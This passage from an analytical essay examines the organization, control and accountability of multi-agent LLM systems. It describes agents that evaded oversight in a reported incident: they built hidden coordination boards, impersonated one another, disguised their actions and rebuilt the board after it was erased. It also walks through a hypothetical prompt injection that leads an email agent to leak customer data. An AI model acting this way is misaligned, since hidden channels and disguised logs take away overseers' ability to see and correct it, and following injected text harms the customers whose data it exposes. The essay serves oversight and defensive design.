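The agents also invented rules for managing shared resources, which worked only when agents chose to follow them. An "owner" controlled a file or a job, and agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then uploaded a backup. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Elsewhere, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead, and another complained that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD.

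The appropriate label depends on the evidence and the date.

| Evidence | Organization it suggests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's design | Separate runs, with no multi-agent system |
| Who could read and write on the board | Shared message pool |
| Who assigned work on July 9 | Partly hierarchical, with one leading coordinator |
| Who assigned work on July 11 | Several coordinators, each with its own helpers |
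| Who could force others to stop | No agent, as far as the rules of the board went |

The first row has no organization label because the agents' outputs were not supposed to affect one another. "Dynamic" does not fit the change either, if the word means that a designer built the system to allow it.

All eleven agents that the investigators' classifier ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early July 12, and activity then fell sharply. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, for unknown reasons, so the fall does not show that the group depended on its coordinators.

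### From no links to 1.4 million

An isolated agent has no links to other agents, so 1,200 isolated agents have none between them. If all of them can read and write on one board, each can send a message to 1,199 others. The number of ordered pairs is

1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800

The pairs are ordered because A may be able to reach B even when B cannot reach A. On a board, if A stops before B arrives, B can read A's old messages but A can never read B's. The full figure is therefore an upper limit, and a system attains it only if every agent is present long enough to read something from every other agent.

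A narrower count includes only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They form 283,556 ordered pairs (533 × 532). More than 90% of these agents joined the attack, most of them quickly.

Possible links also greatly outnumber the ones agents used to address each other. Wijk and colleagues identified 24,778 messages aimed at a particular agent. Even if each had used a different link, they would cover only 1.7% of the 1,438,800 possible links. The researchers think their strict search missed many such messages, and agents also read messages addressed to others or to nobody. Still, a complete graph would give a poor idea of who worked with whom.

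The board can also be drawn with far fewer links: two per agent, one for writing to the board and one for reading from it, or 2,400 in all. This drawing is more useful for prevention because it shows that one shared service created all the other connections. A reviewer who had listed only the links between agents would have found nothing to inspect.

The organization can persist after a board is removed. OpenAI traces improvised boards on the same service back to May 2026. Staff noticed signs of one in late May, and responders identified another in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. On July 6, a switch to a fresh copy of the service erased the messages, but agents built a new board two days later. OpenAI's explanation is that some models had learned during training to use improvised channels, probably by generalizing from practice with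 the official collaboration tool. If so, the tendency to form links was in the models themselves and would not appear in a diagram of the system.

### Reconstructing a structure from logs

Venkatesh and Cui could trace influence easily because their software recorded each claim's references. After an incident, an investigator has to recover the links from whatever records exist. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their method can be extended to map the organization.

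1. Separate the messages from other data. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files.
2. Match each message to the action that posted it. A name on the board is weak evidence, because any agent could post under any name, and one admitted that it had impersonated another by accident.
3. Search the transcripts for agents that read the message and acted on it.
4. Draw an arrow from the writer to each reader, with the time. Mark assignments, vetoes and questions differently, because only some of them indicate authority.

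The investigators tested the second step on 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action. They found a likely author for nearly all the rest. OpenAI had earlier selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set contained only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity, so it would have given a much poorer map.

Gaps in the records affect links more than messages, because identifying a link requires records of both its writer and its reader. If the records cover 30% of activity, and each end of a link has an independent 30% chance of being included, they show both ends of only 9% of links (0.3 × 0.3). At 90% coverage, they show 81%. The two ends are not actually independent, since agents that work together are likely to be in the same set of transcripts. Even so, an investigator who has most of the messages may still lack much of the structure.

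All 100 messages in the test came from the main board, so the test doesn't measure communication elsewhere. Agents also left messages in other parts of the same service and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the service itself, and the investigators' searches suggest that outside channels carried little. Even a little-used channel could matter to the structure, though. If two groups' only contact was one file exchanged through an outside service, the map would show them as unconnected.

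Files are hard to interpret even when the log contains them. The investigators identified 5,855 files on the board and decoded 4,489, but inspected or ran far fewer. A file might contain test results, a program or a list of orders. The log records that one agent sent it and another received it, which is enough to link the two agents but not to tell whether the sender was in charge.

Some records were also incomplete or false. When an agent's environment reset, part of its transcript disappeared, and one agent later found messages it did not remember sending. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions agents had disguised, though all the cases found were small experiments. Logs stored where agents can't change them would reduce this problem, but they would still omit whatever happens on someone else's service.

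There was so much data that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The estimates of who assigned work to whom depend on a model's judgement of what each message meant, so they are less certain than the count of messages.

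## Control and accountability under the same label

A system's organization label does not show who can stop a harmful action or which person is accountable for it, even when the system runs exactly as its developer planned. Two systems with the same communication links can differ on both points.

### Two centralized systems

Suppose a company uses four agents to handle customer complaints. An orchestrator divides the work among three workers and merges their results into a daily report. One worker reads complaints, one looks up customer records and one sends emails. The company could build this system in two ways.

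In the *approval system*, a worker must send each tool request to the orchestrator, which approves or refuses it. A separate program, the gateway, holds the passwords and carries out only approved requests. The orchestrator can also shut down any worker.

In the *delegation system*, the orchestrator only hands out tasks and merges results. Each worker has its own credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a tool) and uses them without requesting permission.

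Surveys would call both systems centralized. In both, the workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator, which satisfies Guo and colleagues' definition. The orchestrator also allocates tasks and integrates results, which satisfies Luo and colleagues' definition.

Now suppose an outsider sends a complaint containing a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a certain address. The first worker copies the instruction into its notes, and the orchestrator passes the notes on. The email worker, which has a copy of the list, follows the instruction and sends the details of 10,000 customers in 20 batches of 500, one batch every 30 seconds.

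In the approval system, the orchestrator could refuse the first batch, but it might not, because it has read the same notes and may mistake the hidden instruction for a genuine order. A fixed rule in the gateway against attaching customer lists would block the email whatever the orchestrator decided. In the delegation system, the orchestrator could have removed the instruction from the notes, but it never sees the request to send the list. If it left the instruction in, only the worker or a limit on the worker's email account could prevent the leak.

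Suppose a monitoring program raises an alarm after two minutes and 15 seconds, when five batches have gone out. In the approval system, the orchestrator refuses the sixth batch, and the leak ends at 2,500 customers. In the delegation system, the orchestrator can message the worker but can't make it stop. Someone has to cancel the worker's credentials, and if this takes ten minutes, all 10,000 customers' details will have leaked.

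| | Approval system | Delegation system |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have blocked the first email | The orchestrator, or the person who set the gateway's rules | The worker, or the person who set its account's limits |
| Who can stop the rest | The orchestrator, at the next request | Whoever can cancel the worker's credentials |
| What the orchestrator's log contains | Every request and the decision on it | The task and the reported result |
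| Which account the email service records | The gateway's | The worker's |

Someone investigating the delegation system would have to match the orchestrator's log with the email service's. The orchestrator's log might contain only "reply to complaints" and "done". Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers about this kind of work for *DiLLS*, a tool for diagnosing centralized systems. One developer often had to infer whether agents had done what they planned, because the logs did not record it.

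The approval system also has a weakness, because its orchestrator both initiates and approves important actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes separating these duties among the practices that companies can carry over from managing people. If the orchestrator misunderstands its job and orders a worker to send the customer list, it will probably approve the request that follows. A different approver, or a fixed rule in the gateway, would provide the missing check.

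Reid and colleagues advise that when one agent creates another, the new agent should generally receive only a subset of its creator's permissions. In the delegation system, however, the workers may have access that the orchestrator lacks. An orchestrator that cannot open customer records can still obtain them by asking a worker that can, so an auditor who checked only the orchestrator's account would underestimate what it can access.

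Neither log shows who is accountable. An entry such as "approved by orchestrator" names a program, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter a program. Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable party should be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. The company would therefore need to record who wrote the approval system's rules and who issued the delegation system's credentials.

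### Rating autonomy and alignment separately

*A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures* (Händler, 2023) comes closer to capturing these differences. It rates each part of a system on two scales. *Autonomy* is how far agents make decisions without relying on the designers' built-in rules. *Alignment* here is how far users can adjust what the system does, although the term usually means that an AI system's behaviour matches human intentions or values.

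| Level | Autonomy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Static: the agents follow fixed rules | Integrated: only the designers set the limits |
| 1 | Adaptive: the agents adjust a given procedure | User-guided: users can set limits before a run |
| 2 | Self-organizing: the agents devise their own procedure | Real-time responsive: users can adjust behaviour during a run |

The taxonomy applies both scales to 12 aspects of a system in four groups:

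- task management (dividing the goal, distributing the tasks and combining the results)
- collaboration (communication rules, prompts and the management of actions)
- composition (creating agents, defining roles, using memory and arranging the network)
- context (connecting tools and data, and using them)

MetaGPT, for example, has level 2 autonomy in dividing the goal but level 0 in distributing tasks, because its sequence of roles is fixed. A single label such as "autonomous" would not show this difference.

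Händler gave seven systems, including MetaGPT, CAMEL and Auto-GPT, a total of 84 alignment ratings. Of these, 72 were level 0, 12 were level 1 and none were level 2. The designers had given agents considerable freedom in some parts of the work but had given users almost no way to intervene. The systems date from 2023, and toolkits such as LangGraph now let developers add human approvals, so the absence of level 2 ratings no longer describes the field.

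The ratings also involve judgement. The longer version of the paper, *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, puts CAMEL's management of actions at level 2 autonomy in the text and level 1 in the table.

The approval and delegation systems could easily receive the same ratings on all 12 aspects. In both, agents divide the goal and choose their actions, and designers decide which tools exist. The approval system gives the orchestrator power over the workers, but the autonomy scale only compares how much agents decide with how much fixed rules decide. If the orchestrator approves requests by its own judgement, a decision has moved from a worker to the orchestrator, so the agents as a group have as much autonomy as before.

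The ratings would differ if something other than an agent controlled the approvals. A strict list of permitted actions in the gateway would lower the autonomy rating for using tools, and a page where users could change that list during a run would raise the alignment rating. The taxonomy therefore shows well how designers, users and agents share decisions, but it does not record which agent can overrule another, who holds the credentials or what the logs contain.

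It also gives little weight to a user's power to block an action. Auto-GPT asks its user to authorize each step unless the user turns this off, yet all 12 of its alignment ratings are level 0. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* explains that users can only permit or halt the next action and cannot revise the plan. But Händler's description of level 2 includes asking users for decisions at critical points, which Auto-GPT arguably does. For the leaked customer list, the power to halt the next action matters most, and a user who had it could have ended the leak even without being able to revise the plan.

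### Tracing a failure to one agent

If nobody stops a harmful action, someone has to find out afterwards which agent caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify that agent from logs. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. One is Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialized agents. An algorithm assembled the other 126 systems, one for each question.

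The researchers looked for the *decisive error* in each run. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

where *τ* is the original run and *τ*′ is the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted accordingly. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Three experts spent about 84 hours finding these errors by hand. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion, so the answers treated as correct are partly a matter of opinion.

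The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, checking one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over tests with and without the solution to the original question.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
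|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53 | 54 | 13 | 4 |
| One step at a time | 31 | 34 | 20 | 8 |
| Repeated halving | 37 | 44 | 20 | 7 |
| Random guess | 29 | 12 | 19 | 4 |

The paper's main figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. On the assembled teams, the best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing. Combining two methods raised the step score on Magentic-One to 12%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

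The stronger reasoning models of the time did not solve the problem. When given the whole log, OpenAI's o1 named the right agent in 41% of Magentic-One's failures and DeepSeek R1 in 57%. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

The results do not show whether failures are easier to trace in centralized systems. Magentic-One is centralized, but Zhang and colleagues did not classify the assembled teams by organization. The assembled teams also took at most ten steps, while Magentic-One's runs took up to 130, and accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell close to zero in the longest logs. A fair test would give the same agents the same tasks under different organizations and compare logs of similar length.

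Such a test should also vary what the logs record. In the delegation system, the emails never pass through the orchestrator, so no method could find them in its log. Tracing is therefore not always easier in a star, even though all messages in a star pass through the center.

A method can be more accurate about a collection of failures than about a single one. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but a customer who wants to know what caused a particular leak needs the answer for that leak to be right.

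The definition of a decisive error also fits debugging better than accountability. In the approval system, the leak involves four mistakes. The first worker copied the hidden instruction, the orchestrator passed it on, the email worker asked to send the list, and the orchestrator approved. Correcting any one would have prevented the leak, so all four are decisive, and the rule selects the earliest, which is the first worker's. An approver always acts after the request, so the rule will tend to assign responsibility to the agent that asks rather than the one that approves. The rule also cannot select the person who allowed customer lists to be sent out by email, because that person does not appear in the log.

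Two tools from 2026 help people read logs rather than replacing the people. In a study by Sheng and colleagues, 12 developers diagnosing a faulty system found more potential errors with layered summaries than with basic logs. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing repeated runs of one task, and describes developers as indispensable because automated diagnosis still performs poorly. Repeated runs matter because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time with identical input. If a system would succeed in 40% of repeats without any change, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the corrected mistake caused the failure. Both tools cover only centralized systems, so they also do not show whether organization affects tracing.

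### Classifying by who governs

Other researchers start from the organization responsible for the agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) assume that one organization configures and deploys every agent. They sort systems into four settings: a single agent, a central orchestrator with specialized delegates, a "swarm" that solves a problem together, and a "task force" in which each agent has its own lasting job. The settings differ in communication links, goals, roles and memory, and the report shows which of six kinds of failure are relevant to each.

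A risk profile for each setting is more useful to a risk manager than a label, because it helps them decide what to test. For example, agents in a swarm may reinforce each other's errors, and the orchestrator in a central system may divide the task badly. But the approval and delegation systems belong to the same setting, so they have the same risk profile.

In one of the report's examples, an agent misreads a chart and forecasts demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500, and a purchasing agent then places rush orders for the larger number. An orchestrator that approved purchases could flag the order before the company paid, while one that only merged results would receive that information afterwards.

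In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Governance | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organization governs every agent | That organization |
| Federated | Several organizations accept shared rules | Each organization for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared framework |
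| Open | No central authority | Each organization for its own agents, and otherwise only joint action |

Suppose the company replaces its email worker with one that a supplier owns and runs. The graph is still a star and the orchestrator has the same tasks, so the organization label stays the same. But the company can no longer cancel the worker's credentials or read its logs unless the contract allows it. The tier changes from singular to federated, which correctly reflects the company's loss of some control.

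The tiers do not separate the original two systems, because one company governs every agent in both. The report's list of governance practices is more helpful for telling them apart. *Attribution* assigns causal responsibility for an outcome to agents and their principals. *Authorization* ensures that each agent acts within a mandate from its principal. *Oversight* keeps the agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and intervene, and *evaluation* establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose. The approval system makes attribution and authorization easier, because each action comes with a request and a decision. It provides oversight only if a person can follow those decisions, and agents may produce them faster than anyone can read them.

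The Australian government commissioned the 2026 report but has not committed to acting on it. In the report, Reid and colleagues recommend other guidance from 2026 for governing single agents, which they treat as the starting point for governing several. This guidance includes Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, and a list of the top ten risks for agent applications from the software-security organization OWASP. The companies they consulted rarely built systems of connected agents on purpose, though some coding tools start worker agents for subtasks. Much of the advice on multi-agent systems therefore anticipates problems that few companies have met.

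### Identifiers and shared records

The practices above depend on knowing which agent did what. Reid and colleagues use *infrastructure for agents* to mean shared services that help agents work together, such as identity registries, common logs, reputation systems and payment systems. They call identity and logging "foundational" controls because other controls rely on them.

An identifier has to refer to one running copy of an agent. If the company runs 12 copies of its email worker under one account, no one can tell from the email service's log which copy sent the customer list. The copies have the same instructions but different histories, and perhaps only one read the hidden text. A useful record would link each copy to the principal it serves, the agent that gave it the task, the credentials it used and the time it ran.

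With such a record, someone investigating the delegation system could match the orchestrator's task to the emails. The company could also revoke one copy's credentials and leave the other 11 running. Identifiers would make the system's failures easier to trace and stop, but no less likely to start, because the system would still have no check before sending an email.

Identifiers help only if agents cannot use each other's, as they could on the board in the Hugging Face incident. Inside one company, the gateway or email service can verify each copy. Between companies, someone has to run the registry and decide who may join, which is why Reid and colleagues place some controls beyond the reach of any single organization.

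### The defence of organization labels

A defender of the surveys could reply that organization labels were meant to describe designs, not to assign responsibility. A diagram of a company's departments isn't wrong because it leaves out who can sign cheques. On this view, the two example systems show only that readers should not use the labels to assign responsibility.

This is a good defence of Guo and colleagues, who define their structures by communication. It is weaker for definitions that include authority. Sheng and colleagues describe a centralized system as one in which a single authority oversees and manages all agents, while *InconLens* describes one agent that coordinates the others and collects their results. Both give Magentic-One as the example. The delegation system fits the second description but fits the first only loosely, since its orchestrator oversees tasks and not actions.

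The defence fails when authors draw safety conclusions from the label. Reid and colleagues (2025) call the orchestrator a "single point of control with broad oversight". This is true of the approval system, but in the delegation system every worker controls its own tools. Zhu and colleagues advise centralizing where routing must be traceable, but this advice is also incomplete. The delegation system's orchestrator makes every routing decision, yet its log does not include the leaked emails.

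The most common conclusion is that a centralized system has a single point of failure, as Tran and colleagues warn. The consequences depend on the kind of failure and on who holds the credentials.

| What happens | Approval system | Delegation system |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator crashes | No worker can use a tool | Workers can finish their current tasks unsupervised |
| An attacker controls the orchestrator | It can approve anything the gateway's rules allow | It can assign harmful tasks, but workers may refuse them |
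| An attacker controls one worker | The worker still needs approval | The worker can use its credentials at once |

If the company mainly fears interruptions, the warning applies more strongly to the approval system, where a crash stops all work immediately. During a leak, however, the same crash would help by preventing further emails from leaving. The delegation system is also more exposed to leaks because an attacker who controls the email worker can send out the customer list without the orchestrator.
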